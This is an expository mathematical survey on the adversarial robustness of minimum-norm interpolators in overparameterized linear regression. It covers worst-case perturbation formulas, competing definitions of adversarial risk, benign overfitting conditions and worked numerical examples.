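# Adversarial risk of minimum-norm interpolators in overparameterized linear regression

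## The model, the estimator and the two risks

Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. With more features than training examples, infinitely many choices of weights fit every training label exactly, including any random errors in the labels. Each such choice is an interpolator. Work from 2019 onwards showed that the minimum-norm interpolator, whose weights have the smallest overall size, can predict new cases almost as well as the best possible rule, although statistics textbooks had long used a perfect fit to noisy data as the typical example of a bad model.

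An adversarial attack makes a small change to a new input, chosen to make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. The model's adversarial risk is its average squared error under such attacks, and it can be large even when the ordinary error is small. Both errors have fairly simple formulas for the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression, which makes it a convenient case for studying whether a fit to noise that is harmless on ordinary inputs is also harmless under attack.

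### The minimum-norm interpolator

The training data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Each input xᵢ is a vector of p features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and each label follows

yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ + εᵢ,

where θ is the true parameter vector and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ², independently of the inputs. Stack the inputs as the rows of an n × p matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The ratio γ = p/n exceeds 1, and X has rank n, so the equation Xb = y has a whole affine space of solutions, of dimension p − n. The minimum-norm interpolator is the solution with the smallest Euclidean (ℓ2) norm:

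θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Multiplying the formula for θ̂ by X gives y, so θ̂ interpolates the data. Any other interpolator has the form θ̂ + v with Xv = 0 and v ≠ 0. Since θ̂ is a linear combination of the rows of X, it is orthogonal to v, so ‖θ̂ + v‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖v‖² > ‖θ̂‖².

We will use a toy case with one training example and two features throughout. Let θ = (1.5, 1) and let the training input be (2, 1), so the label without noise is 4. Noise of +1 makes the label 5. The interpolators are the points (a, b) on the line 2a + b = 5. The minimum-norm interpolator is the point on that line closest to the origin, θ̂ = (2, 1).

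This solution is usually singled out because gradient descent finds it without an explicit penalty on the norm. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. Each step of gradient descent on the squared training error adds a combination of the training inputs to the current weights, so a run that starts at zero stays in the span of those inputs. With a step size of at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the run converges to an interpolator, and θ̂ is the only interpolator in the span. θ̂ is also the limit of ridge regression, which minimizes (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², as the penalty λ shrinks to zero, so it is also called the ridgeless estimator.

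Other training methods can select different interpolators. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that, in various regimes, the optimizers Adam and SignSGD select the interpolator whose largest weight in absolute value is smallest. They add that most of the theory still concerns the ℓ2 case, and that many of its techniques depend on the closed formula above, which other norms typically lack.

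Substituting y = Xθ + ε into the formula splits the estimator in two:

θ̂ = Φθ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, with Φ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

The matrix Φ projects orthogonally onto the span of the training inputs, so Φθ is the part of the true vector that affects the training responses. The other term is the fitted noise. In the toy case the projected signal is (1.6, 0.8) and the fitted noise is (0.4, 0.2).

An orthogonal projection never increases a vector's Euclidean length, so with noise-free labels θ̂ would be no longer than θ. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) conclude from this that any serious fragility to ℓ2 attacks must come from the fitted noise. The argument is specific to Euclidean length, because a projection can increase the ℓ1 norm (sum of absolute entries). For example, projecting (1, 0) onto the direction of (2, 1) gives (0.8, 0.4),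 which raises the ℓ1 norm from 1 to 1.2.

### The worst change to one input

The standard risk of θ̂ is the expected squared gap between its prediction and the true noise-free value at a fresh input x:

R = E[(xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ)²] = (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ).

For the adversarial risk, an attacker may first add a perturbation δ whose norm is at most the attack budget α:

R_adv = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of ((x + δ)ᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ)² ].

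The true value is still evaluated at the unchanged input. In both formulas, the expectation is over the fresh input, with the training set held fixed. Hao and Zhang use this definition but also average over the training noise and over random signs of the entries of θ. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, apply the same definition to regression functions that need not be linear and describe it as widely adopted.

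The maximum looks awkward but has a closed form. Write e = xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ for the residual, the error before any attack. After the attack the error is e + δᵀθ̂, so the perturbation matters only through the single number t = δᵀθ̂. How large can t be? By definition the dual norm ‖θ̂‖∗ is the largest value of δᵀθ̂ over perturbations of norm at most 1. So t ranges over the interval from −α‖θ̂‖∗ to α‖θ̂‖∗, and because δ can be scaled down or reversed, t can take every value in it. The function (e + t)² is a parabola that opens upwards, and its maximum on the interval sits at the end whose sign agrees with e. Therefore

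max over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of (e + δᵀθ̂)² = (|e| + α‖θ̂‖∗)².

For attacks of bounded ℓ2 norm the dual norm is again the ℓ2 norm, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The worst perturbation points along the estimator itself:

δ = α · sign(e) · θ̂/‖θ̂‖₂.

For ℓ∞ attacks, which may change each feature by up to α, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the attacker moves every feature by the full amount in whichever direction helps:

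δⱼ = α · sign(e) · sign(θ̂ⱼ).

If e is zero, either sign works. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, use Hölder's inequality to prove the formula for all ℓp attacks. They add that the fast gradient sign method, an attack on neural networks, applies the ℓ∞ construction to a linear approximation of the network.

At the new input (1, 1), the toy estimator (2, 1) predicts 3 where the truth is 2.5, a squared error of 0.25. An ℓ2 attack with α = 0.1 shifts the input by about (0.089, 0.045) and the prediction by 0.1 · √5 ≈ 0.224, which raises the squared error to 0.524. An ℓ∞ attack with the same α shifts both features by 0.1 and the prediction by 0.1 · 3 = 0.3, which raises the squared error to 0.64. The estimator's ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, 3 and √5, are close because it has only two features. With p features, the ℓ1 norm can be up to √p times the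 ℓ2 norm, or 100 times when p = 10,000.

The worst perturbation direction is the same for every input, up to sign. An attacker who has learned θ̂ therefore only needs to know, for each input, whether the model's prediction is too high or too low.

### From one input to the average

Averaging the squared sum over fresh inputs gives

R_adv = R + 2α‖θ̂‖∗ · E|e| + α²‖θ̂‖∗².

The middle term cannot be negative, so R + α²‖θ̂‖∗² is a lower bound. (This is also exactly the risk under a lazier attacker, one who knows the worst direction but picks the sign by tossing a coin: the middle term then averages out.) For an upper bound, E|e| never exceeds √R, which gives R_adv ≤ (√R + α‖θ̂‖∗)², and (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²). Together,

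R + α²‖θ̂‖∗² ≤ R_adv ≤ 2(R + α²‖θ̂‖∗²).

These bounds assume nothing about the distribution of the inputs beyond finite variance. They determine the adversarial risk, up to a factor of 2, from the standard risk and α‖θ̂‖∗, the scaled norm of the estimate. Statisticians were already computing both the risk and the norm for other reasons. Ribeiro and Schön conclude that where the standard risk stays small, the adversarial risk grows without limit if and only if α‖θ̂‖∗ does.

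With Gaussian inputs the middle term is explicit as well. The residual is then itself Gaussian with mean zero and variance R, and the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) · √R, or about 0.80√R. Hence

R_adv = R + 2α√(2/π) · √R · ‖θ̂‖∗ + α²‖θ̂‖∗².

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, state this for attacks in any norm and show that the simpler expression (√R + α‖θ̂‖∗)² exceeds the exact value by a factor of at most 2/(1 + √(2/π)) ≈ 1.1124. The factor is largest when √R and α‖θ̂‖∗ are equal. For example, if R = 0.04, α = 0.1 and ‖θ̂‖∗ = 2, both terms are 0.2. The lower bound is then 0.08, the exact value is about 0.144 and the simpler expression gives 0.16.

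The risk and the norm respond very differently to fitted noise. Averaged over the training noise, the noise adds

(σ²/n) · tr(Σ̂⁺Σ) to R, and (σ²/n) · tr(Σ̂⁺) to ‖θ̂‖₂²,

where Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the sample covariance and Σ̂⁺ its pseudoinverse; Hastie and colleagues derive the first expression and Ribeiro and Schön give both. The only difference is the factor Σ. Standard risk discounts an error in a given direction by how much inputs vary in that direction. The norm applies no discount, because an attacker can push an input in a direction in which natural inputs hardly move.

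### Other definitions in use

Papers on this subject define adversarial risk in several ways, and a number from one is not always comparable with a number from another.

Ribeiro and Schön measure the error against the noisy label y of the fresh input instead of its noise-free value, as do Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) in *Robust Linear Regression* (a second paper by the same pair, with the same main title). The residual then contains the label noise, and with Gaussian inputs and noise the exact formula holds with R + σ² in place of R. This is more than a constant shift, since σ² also enters the middle term. With σ = 1, ‖θ‖∗ = 1 and α = 0.1, the attack raises the error of the true parameter θ from 1 to about 1.17 against the noisy label, but only from 0 to 0.01 against the noise-free value. The increase is larger against the noisy label because an attacker who can see that label can enlarge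 an error that no model could have avoided.

A deeper disagreement concerns what the right answer is once the input has changed. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions used for classifiers into three groups, which compare the prediction at the changed input with the truth at the original input, the truth at the changed input, or the model's prediction at the original input. The three agree if the model was right at the original input and small changes never alter the truth. Diochnos and colleagues showed on a simple learning problem that they can otherwise give significantly different results, and argued for using the truth at the changed input because only this guarantees that the model has made a mistake.

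In a linear model, perturbing the input by δ changes the true response by δᵀθ. If the target moves with the input, the error after the attack is e + δᵀ(θ̂ − θ), and the same derivation gives a worst-case squared error of (|e| + α‖θ̂ − θ‖∗)². Which version is preferable depends on what the perturbation represents. If it corrupts the measurement of a quantity that has not changed, the target should stay fixed, because the goal is to recover the truth at the original input. If the attacker really alters the object, the target should move. The choice hardly matters for the largest effects, because ‖θ̂ − θ‖∗ and ‖θ̂‖∗ differ by at most ‖θ‖∗ by the triangle inequality, so if θ stays bounded and one of them tends to infinity, the other does too. The choice matters a good deal for mild effects, because an estimator that shrinks towards zero can have lower adversarial risk than θ when the target is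 fixed, but no estimator can when the target moves.

A third approach restricts the attacker. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, allow only "consistent" perturbations, those that leave the distribution of the label unchanged. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, put this into practice for linear models by requiring δᵀθ = 0. Fixed and moving targets then coincide, and an ℓ2 attacker can exploit only the component of θ̂ orthogonal to θ, written θ̂⊥ below. For standard Gaussian inputs, with a the length of the error along θ and o the length of θ̂⊥, the standard risk is a² + o² and Donhauser and colleagues obtain

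R_adv = a² + (1 + α²)o² + 2α√(2/π) · o · √(a² + o²).

An error along θ adds as much to the risk as before, except for its contribution to the last term, while an orthogonal error adds more as the perturbation budget grows.

The table shows how far the definitions part ways on the toy estimator, for ℓ2 attacks with α = 0.1.

| Definition | What the attack adds to the size of the residual | Toy case | Adversarial risk of θ itself |
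|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise-free target | α‖θ̂‖₂ | 0.224 | α²‖θ‖₂² |
| Noisy label as target | α‖θ̂‖₂ | 0.224 | σ² + 2α√(2/π)σ‖θ‖₂ + α²‖θ‖₂² (Gaussian noise) |
| Target moves with the input | α‖θ̂ − θ‖₂ | 0.050 | 0 |
| Perturbations orthogonal to θ | α‖θ̂⊥‖₂ | 0.028 | 0 |

From here on, adversarial risk is defined with the fixed noise-free target. The true parameter θ then has no residual, so its adversarial risk is exactly α²‖θ‖∗², which is the baseline for every comparison. If an estimator and θ both have an adversarial risk of 0.01 under the same attack budget, overfitting has not raised the estimator's risk above the baseline.

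Other estimators can have adversarial risk below this baseline. Scetbon and Dohmatob show for Gaussian inputs and ℓ2 attacks that θ minimizes the adversarial risk only up to the budget α = √(2/π) · ‖θ‖₂/√(θᵀΣ⁻¹θ), which is about 0.80 when all features are independent with variance 1. Beyond that budget, a shrunken version of θ does better. At large budgets, even the zero vector does better than θ, because its prediction doesn't depend on the input and its adversarial risk is therefore θᵀΣθ at every budget.

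### The scale of the inputs

Whether α = 1 is a small attack depends on the units of the features. Dividing every input by a factor c, in both training and testing, changes the minimum-norm interpolator from θ̂ to cθ̂. The predictions and the standard risk stay the same, but the norm becomes c‖θ̂‖∗, so a budget of α on the new inputs has the same effect as a budget of cα on the old ones. Ribeiro and Schön prove that, for each prediction, dividing the inputs by c is equivalent to multiplying the attack budget by c.

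This rescaling can reverse a conclusion if c depends on p. Independent features of variance 1 give inputs of length about √p, so with p = 10,000 an ℓ2 attack of size 1 changes the input by about one percent of its length. After dividing the inputs by √p, their length is about 1, so an attack of size 1 is about as large as the input. For ℓ∞ attacks the matching factor is √(log p), the order of the largest entry of an unscaled input. Dohmatob and Scetbon therefore call an attack small only if α becomes negligible relative to the average norm of an input as p grows.

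The change of units multiplies both the true parameter θ and the estimator by c, so the baseline rises by the same factor c². Ratios to the baseline therefore stay the same, provided the budgets match. Shrinking the inputs while holding θ fixed, by contrast, weakens the signal relative to the noise.

### Benign overfitting and effective ranks

An interpolator fits the noisy labels exactly, so its weights must include the effect of the noise. Overfitting is benign when the standard risk still tends to zero as n grows. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. The inputs need a long covariance tail, meaning a great many directions in which they vary only a little. In so many dimensions, the tail parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal. The estimator can therefore fit the noise in one training example by adding a little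 weight along that example's tail part. This barely changes the prediction for a fresh input, whose tail part is nearly orthogonal to those of the training examples.

A tail that is too short or too steep does not do this. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) follows earlier work in calling overfitting tempered when the noise contribution to the risk converges to a positive value, and catastrophic when it diverges.

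To make "long" and "steep" precise, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the inputs along its principal directions. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks for what remains after the top k directions:

r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

(R_k is unrelated to the standard risk R.) Both r_k and R_k count directions, giving less weight to those with smaller eigenvalues. If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both are the number of those eigenvalues; in general r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². The critical index k∗ is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a fixed constant. It separates the strong directions, which the estimator learns, from the tail that absorbs the noise.

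For example, let n = 100 and b = 2, so that r_k has to reach 200. Suppose the spectrum has one eigenvalue of 10, four eigenvalues of 1, and a tail of 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, which sum to 10. Then r₀ = 24/10 = 2.4. Dropping the largest eigenvalue gives r₁ = 14, and the next values are 13, 12 and 11. At k = 5 only the tail is left, and r₅ = 10/0.001 = 10,000, so k∗ = 5. R₅ is also 10,000 because the tail eigenvalues are all equal. If the tail instead had 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.005 and 5,000 of 0.001, it would still sum to 10, but r₅ would be 2,000 and R₅ about 3,300.

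Bartlett and colleagues prove, for inputs with light-tailed, independent components along the principal directions, that the fitted noise contributes to the standard risk an amount of the order of

σ²(k∗/n + n/R_k∗),

with bounds on both sides that differ by constant factors and a mild dependence on the confidence level. The term k∗/n is the familiar price of estimating k∗ weights from n examples, and n/R_k∗ is the price of storing noise in the tail. For the flat-tailed spectrum the expression is σ²(0.05 + 0.01) = 0.06σ². As a check, the sharper approximation that Laitinen Imanov and colleagues use, which works through the implicit ridge τ (the penalty that the tail in effect applies to the strong directions), gives about 0.055σ².

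By contrast, when the eigenvalues halve at every step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), r_k = 2 and R_k = 3 for every k. The effective rank never reaches bn, so no critical index exists, and the standard risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ² however large the sample.

According to Bartlett and colleagues, overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k∗/n and n/R_k∗ all tend to zero with the largest eigenvalue held fixed. Hao and Zhang use a four-part condition that also depends on where θ lies. The eigenvalues must fall slowly enough to leave a long tail, but their sum must stay small compared with n. A fixed infinite spectrum can barely satisfy both requirements. Among eigenvalues of the form k⁻ˢ · (ln(k + 1))⁻ᵘ, only s = 1 with u > 1 works. Spectra that change with n can satisfy them much more easily, for example by adding a large number of tiny, roughly equal variances to almost any rapidly decaying spectrum.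 Small changes in the tail can also stop overfitting from being benign. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues construct pairs of covariance matrices whose difference becomes negligible relative to their size, although the noise contribution vanishes for one and tends to about 0.17σ² for the other.

The flat-tailed spectrum also shows why none of this determines the adversarial risk. A noise coefficient of size 1 along a single tail direction adds 0.001 to the standard risk. It also adds 1 to ‖θ̂‖₂². For an attack of size α = 0.1, about two percent of the length of a typical input, this adds 0.01 to α²‖θ̂‖₂². That is ten times the increase in standard risk, and the ratio would be 100 if the tail variances were 0.0001.

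## Features of equal variance: more features lower the ℓ2 adversarial risk

In the flat-tailed spectrum, fitted noise did little harm to the standard risk because it lay in directions in which inputs hardly vary. When all features have equal variance, no such directions exist. Suppose the covariance is the identity, so that the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1 (the usual term is isotropic). The standard risk is then just the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, R = ‖θ̂ − θ‖₂². Writing r for ‖θ‖₂, the triangle inequality gives

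‖θ̂‖₂ ≤ r + √R.

An estimator with small standard risk therefore has an ℓ2 norm not much larger than that of θ, so at a fixed budget its ℓ2 adversarial risk is not far above the baseline α²r². But the minimum-norm interpolator's standard risk is not small in this model, so its standard and adversarial risks can still move in different directions as the number of features grows.

### The two limits

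Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together, with p/n tending to γ and with r and σ fixed. For γ above 1 they obtain

R → r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1),

‖θ̂‖₂² → r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1),

both averaged over the training noise. The inputs need not be Gaussian: independent features with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above 4 are enough. Since r is fixed, a larger γ means that the same amount of signal is spread over more features. The extra features bring no extra information.

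The terms in r² come from the projection Φ, which keeps only the part of θ in the n-dimensional span of the training inputs. Because the Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, this subspace captures a fraction n/p of r² on average, for any θ. This fraction, r²/γ, contributes to the estimator's squared norm, while the remaining r²(1 − 1/γ) is signal that the estimator misses and contributes to the risk.

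The σ² terms in the two formulas differed only by the factor Σ, which is now the identity, so they are equal. Their size is easiest to estimate when p is much larger than n, because each training input then has length about √p and is nearly orthogonal to the others. To fit the error εᵢ, the estimator adds roughly εᵢ/p times the input xᵢ, a vector of squared length εᵢ²/p. Together, these n vectors have squared length about nσ²/p = σ²/γ. Overlap between the inputs raises this a little. For Gaussian features, the exact average is σ²n/(p − n − 1), which is 1.003σ² for n = 300 and p = 600, close to the limit of σ².

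Near γ = 1 the overlap becomes severe. The singular values of X lie roughly between √p − √n and √p + √n, and fitting the labels requires dividing by these values. At γ = 1.1 the smallest is about 0.05√n, and the noise term reaches 10σ². This term diverges as γ approaches 1 from either side. For γ below 1, the estimator is ordinary least squares, with limits of σ²γ/(1 − γ) for the risk and r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) for the squared norm.

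In double descent, the risk peaks at γ = 1 and then falls for a second time. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) analyses this pattern for the same estimator when the model uses a random selection of the relevant features, so that an additional feature adds information. In the isotropic model with every relevant feature included, the standard risk only rises until γ = 1, so the first descent is missing.

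### Where the two risks part

Beyond the peak the standard risk can turn upwards again, because the lost signal grows while the noise term shrinks. The turning point follows from setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero:

r²/γ² = σ²/(γ − 1)², so r(γ − 1) = σγ, so γ = r/(r − σ).

This minimum requires r > σ, and the risk there is 2rσ − σ². Hastie and colleagues give the same location in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio. Ribeiro and Schön print r/(r + σ), presumably a sign error, since that value is always below 1 and the formula applies only above 1. If r ≤ σ, the standard risk has no such minimum and falls steadily towards r².

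Ribeiro and Schön simulated the isotropic model with n = 300, r² = 2 and σ² = 1, varying the number of features and repeating the experiment ten times. The ℓ2 adversarial risk also showed double descent, and the results closely followed the range that the limits predict. The standard risk is lowest at γ ≈ 3.41, or about 1,020 features, and rises after that, but the adversarial risk with an attack budget of 2 kept falling.

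The lower bound R + α²‖θ̂‖₂² helps explain the difference. Substituting the limits gives

r² + (α² − 1)r²/γ + (1 + α²)σ²/(γ − 1).

When additional features reduce the squared signal length of the estimate by one unit, the standard risk rises by one unit and the attack term falls by α² units. For α above 1, the sum of the two therefore falls at every γ, and the noise term falls as well.

For Gaussian features the limits can go straight into the exact formula for the adversarial risk. The table does this for α = 2, with the signal and noise of the simulation. (Against the noisy label, which Ribeiro and Schön use, the values at γ = 2 and γ = 10 would be about 18.8 and 7.2.)

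| Predictor | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator, γ = 1.1 | 10.18 | 11.82 | 92.5 |
| Interpolator, γ = 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 16.4 |
| Interpolator, γ = 3.41 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 10.1 |
| Interpolator, γ = 5 | 1.85 | 0.65 | 7.9 |
| Interpolator, γ = 10 | 1.91 | 0.31 | 5.6 |
| Interpolator, γ = 100 | 1.99 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| True parameter θ | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Zero for every input | 2 | 0 | 2 |

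When γ is about 5 or more, the interpolator has a lower adversarial risk than the true parameter. No least-squares fit with γ below 1 achieves this in the limit, because its norm is at least r. So at this budget the adversarial risk is lowest in the overparameterized regime, although the standard risk is lowest in the underparameterized regime.

With a weak attack (α = 0.1), the adversarial risk falls to a local minimum of 2.031 between γ = 5 and γ = 6, rises to 2.041 near γ = 20, and then declines towards 2.

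### A bound for finite samples

The limits don't show how likely an unusually long estimate is at a given n. Ribeiro and Schön prove that, for constants c and C that they leave unspecified and any t below √γ,

‖θ̂‖₂ ≤ r(1 + t)/√γ + σ(1 + t)/(C√γ − 1)

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−ct²n). The theorem requires p > n and sub-Gaussian noise and features, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. The distribution of the inputs must also look the same after any rotation. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy this, as do inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. Features that are independent random signs do not, although their covariance is the identity.

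The proof bounds the two parts of the estimator separately. Rotation invariance makes the span of the training inputs a uniformly random subspace, so the length of a fixed vector's projection onto it concentrates around √(n/p) times the original length. The proof bounds the fitted noise by the length of the noise vector times the largest factor by which X could amplify it.

This worst-case factor makes the bound loose near the peak. For Gaussian features C is essentially 1, and the noise part of the bound (with t = 0) is σ/(√γ − 1), whereas the actual length is about σ/√(γ − 1). At γ = 1.1 the bound gives 20σ and the actual length is 3.2σ. At γ = 10 they are much closer, at 0.46σ and 0.33σ. The bound's main conclusion, that the norm decays like 1/√γ, agrees with the limits.

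### Comparison with predicting zero

The last row of the table gives a baseline for the others: predicting zero for every input has a risk of r² = 2, with or without an attack. At γ = 2 the interpolator has the same standard risk as this baseline and eight times the adversarial risk. At γ = 10 its standard risk is 0.09 lower than the baseline's, but its adversarial risk is still almost three times as high.

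Dohmatob and Scetbon describe the adversarial risk as a tension between the standard risk, which is smallest at θ, and the dual norm, which is smallest at zero. For isotropic Gaussian features, θ is the best linear predictor up to a budget α of about 0.80. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) derives the exact best predictor for larger budgets. Between 0.80 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, it is a scaled-down θ. At α = 1, for example, it is θ/2, with an adversarial risk of 0.90r². From 1.25 upwards, the best predictor is zero.

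So at α = 2 no linear predictor can have an adversarial risk below 2, and the interpolator's risk approaches 2 only because the interpolator approaches the zero vector. At α = 0.5 the true parameter is the best predictor, with an adversarial risk of 0.5. More features still lower the interpolator's risk there, from 4.1 at γ = 2 to 2.6 at γ = 10, but the limit is again 2, four times the true parameter's risk.

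The interpolator is also not a particularly good way to shrink θ. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) proves that in this model the optimal trade-offs between standard and adversarial risk are all shrunken copies of θ. The interpolator is roughly θ/γ plus an error orthogonal to θ, which consists of misdirected signal and fitted noise. At γ = 10 its squared length is 0.31, of which only 0.02 lies along θ. At α = 2, θ/10 alone would have an adversarial risk of about 2.3, compared with 5.6 for the interpolator.

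The continuing fall in the table depends on the target being fixed. If the target moves with the input, the attack acts on ‖θ̂ − θ‖₂, which equals √R for isotropic features. The adversarial risk is then the standard risk multiplied by 1 + 2α√(2/π) + α², which is 8.19 at α = 2. Both risks therefore reach their minimum at γ ≈ 3.41, and the adversarial risk rises from 15.0 there to 15.7 at γ = 10.

The drop in adversarial risk also depends on holding the attack budget α fixed while the inputs get longer. With n = 300, a budget of 2 is about 8 percent of the length of a typical input at γ = 2 and under 4 percent at γ = 10. Ribeiro and Schön show that when the inputs are rescaled to constant length, the squared parameter norm levels off as features are added instead of going to zero. With the attack kept at 8 percent of input length, the adversarial risk falls from 16.4 at γ = 2 to 13.6 at γ =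 10, close to its limit of about 13.5. Most of the drop to 5.6 under a fixed α therefore comes from the attack shrinking relative to the inputs.

The same formulas imply that more training data can increase the adversarial risk. With p fixed at 3,000 and α at 2, raising n from 300 to 1,500 lowers γ from 10 to 2. The adversarial risk then rises from 5.6 to 16.4, while the standard risk barely changes. Ribeiro and Schön also point out this effect. It occurs because a larger training set increases the interpolator's ℓ2 norm, since the interpolator recovers more of the signal and has more noise to fit.

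The minimum-norm interpolator has a robustness guarantee, but only on its training inputs. Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimize the worst-case squared error on those inputs, and a theorem in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) states that the interpolator solves this problem for every budget α up to a threshold, which increases with p/n. For weights b with training errors eᵢ, adversarial training minimizes the average of (|eᵢ| + α‖b‖₂)². Moving away from an exact fit raises this average by an amount proportional to α, while shortening b lowers it by an amount proportional to α², so an exact fit is optimal for small α. Donhauser and colleagues remark that ℓ2 adversarial training prevents regression estimators from interpolating, but by this theorem that can hold only above the threshold. The interpolator fits the training data exactly,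 but on a fresh input at γ = 10 it misses nine tenths of the signal even before the attack.

This lost signal also prevents overfitting from being benign in this model. Increasing γ shrinks the noise term but loses more signal, so no γ makes both small. With r² = 2 and σ² = 1, the lowest standard risk for any γ above 1 is about 1.83, only slightly better than the risk of 2 from predicting zero. In the terms of Bartlett and colleagues, the whole spectrum belongs to the tail. The effective rank r₀ equals p, so r₀/n equals γ and cannot tend to zero, as it would have to for benign overfitting.

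## One strong direction and a long flat tail: a worked example

Overfitting can become benign when the signal lies in a direction of much higher variance than the rest. The simplest such model has one strong feature of variance 1 and p weak features of variance T/p each, so the tail sum is T. All features are independent and Gaussian. The noise-free response depends only on the strong feature, and the true parameter is θ = (1, 0, …, 0). (This makes p + 1 features, but the difference from p is negligible below.) In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) study the same model with any fixed number of strong features, and call the weak ones "junk features".

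### How the tail absorbs the noise

Let the vector u hold the n training values of the strong feature, and let the rows of the n × p matrix Z hold the tail parts of the training inputs. The matrix that θ̂ has to invert is then

XXᵀ = uuᵀ + ZZᵀ.

A diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is the squared length of one example's tail part, which is close to T because it is a sum of p small independent terms. An off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different examples' tail parts, with mean zero and typical size T/√p. With T = 1 and p = 10,000, the diagonal entries are about 1 and the others about 0.01, so the tail parts are nearly orthogonal. The combined effect of the small entries is larger, and for n = 100 the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ range from roughly 0.81 to 1.21. As a first approximation, though, ZZᵀ is T times the identity matrix.

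With that substitution the estimator has a simple form:

θ̂₁ ≈ uᵀy / (‖u‖² + T),

θ̂_tail ≈ Zᵀ(y − uθ̂₁)/T.

The first line is ridge regression on the strong feature alone, with penalty λ = T/n, which is the implicit ridge τ ≈ T/n. The second line uses the tail to fit the residuals from the ridge fit. The estimator divides each example's residual by T and adds that multiple of the example's tail part to the weights. Since the tail part has squared length T, this adds the full residual back to the example's prediction.

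Zhou and colleagues prove the equivalence as a limit. As p tends to infinity with n fixed, the expected risk of the minimum-norm interpolator converges to that of ridge regression on the strong features with penalty T/n. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) has a similar theorem for features added on purpose. Appending many low-variance noise features to a data set and running minimum-norm least squares regularizes the original coefficients as a ridge penalty would.

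The sizes of both risks follow from these two lines. Since ‖u‖² is about n, the strong weight is about (1 + uᵀε/n)/(1 + T/n). Shrinkage makes it too small by about T/n, and the label noise gives it an error of variance about σ²/n. The residuals consist almost entirely of label noise, so their total squared length is about nσ². Storing them in the tail gives θ̂_tail a squared length of about nσ²/T. A fresh input has variance T/p in each tail direction, so the stored noise adds only (T/p) · (nσ²/T) = nσ²/p to the standard risk. When T is much smaller than n, and n much smaller than p, the totals are

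R ≈ (T/n)² + σ²(1/n + n/p),

‖θ̂‖₂² ≈ 1 + nσ²/T.

The number of weak features, p, appears only in the first formula. Splitting the same tail variance among more features reduces the stored noise's effect on predictions for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't shorten the weight vector.

### An exactly equivalent ridge problem

The approximation ZZᵀ ≈ T·I fails when p is only a few times n, and it says nothing about spectra without a clean gap. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, give a description with exact constants for general covariances. They compare θ̂ with an estimator in a much simpler problem, where each principal direction i supplies one noisy observation,

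zᵢ = √λᵢ · θᵢ + (ω/√n) · gᵢ,

with independent standard Gaussian gᵢ. Ridge regression with penalty τ then estimates each coordinate separately:

√λᵢ · zᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) = λᵢθᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) + (ω/√n) · √λᵢ · gᵢ/(λᵢ + τ).

Two conditions fix the constants. The implicit ridge τ is the positive solution of

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ),

and the noise level satisfies ω² = σ² + R, because signal that the estimator misses disturbs the fit in the same way as label noise. The theorem concerns functions of the estimator whose value never changes by more than the estimator itself moves. With high probability, such a function takes nearly the same value at θ̂ as it does on average in the simpler problem. The Euclidean norm is a function of this kind, and so is √R after division by √λ₁.

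In the equation for τ, the term λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) is the fraction of the signal in direction i that the estimator recovers on average. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues describe the equation as a conservation law, since the fractions always sum to n. With n = 100, p = 10,000 and T = 1, the solution is τ = 0.0100. The fraction is 0.99 for the strong direction and about 0.0099 for each of the 10,000 tail directions, which add up to the remaining 99.

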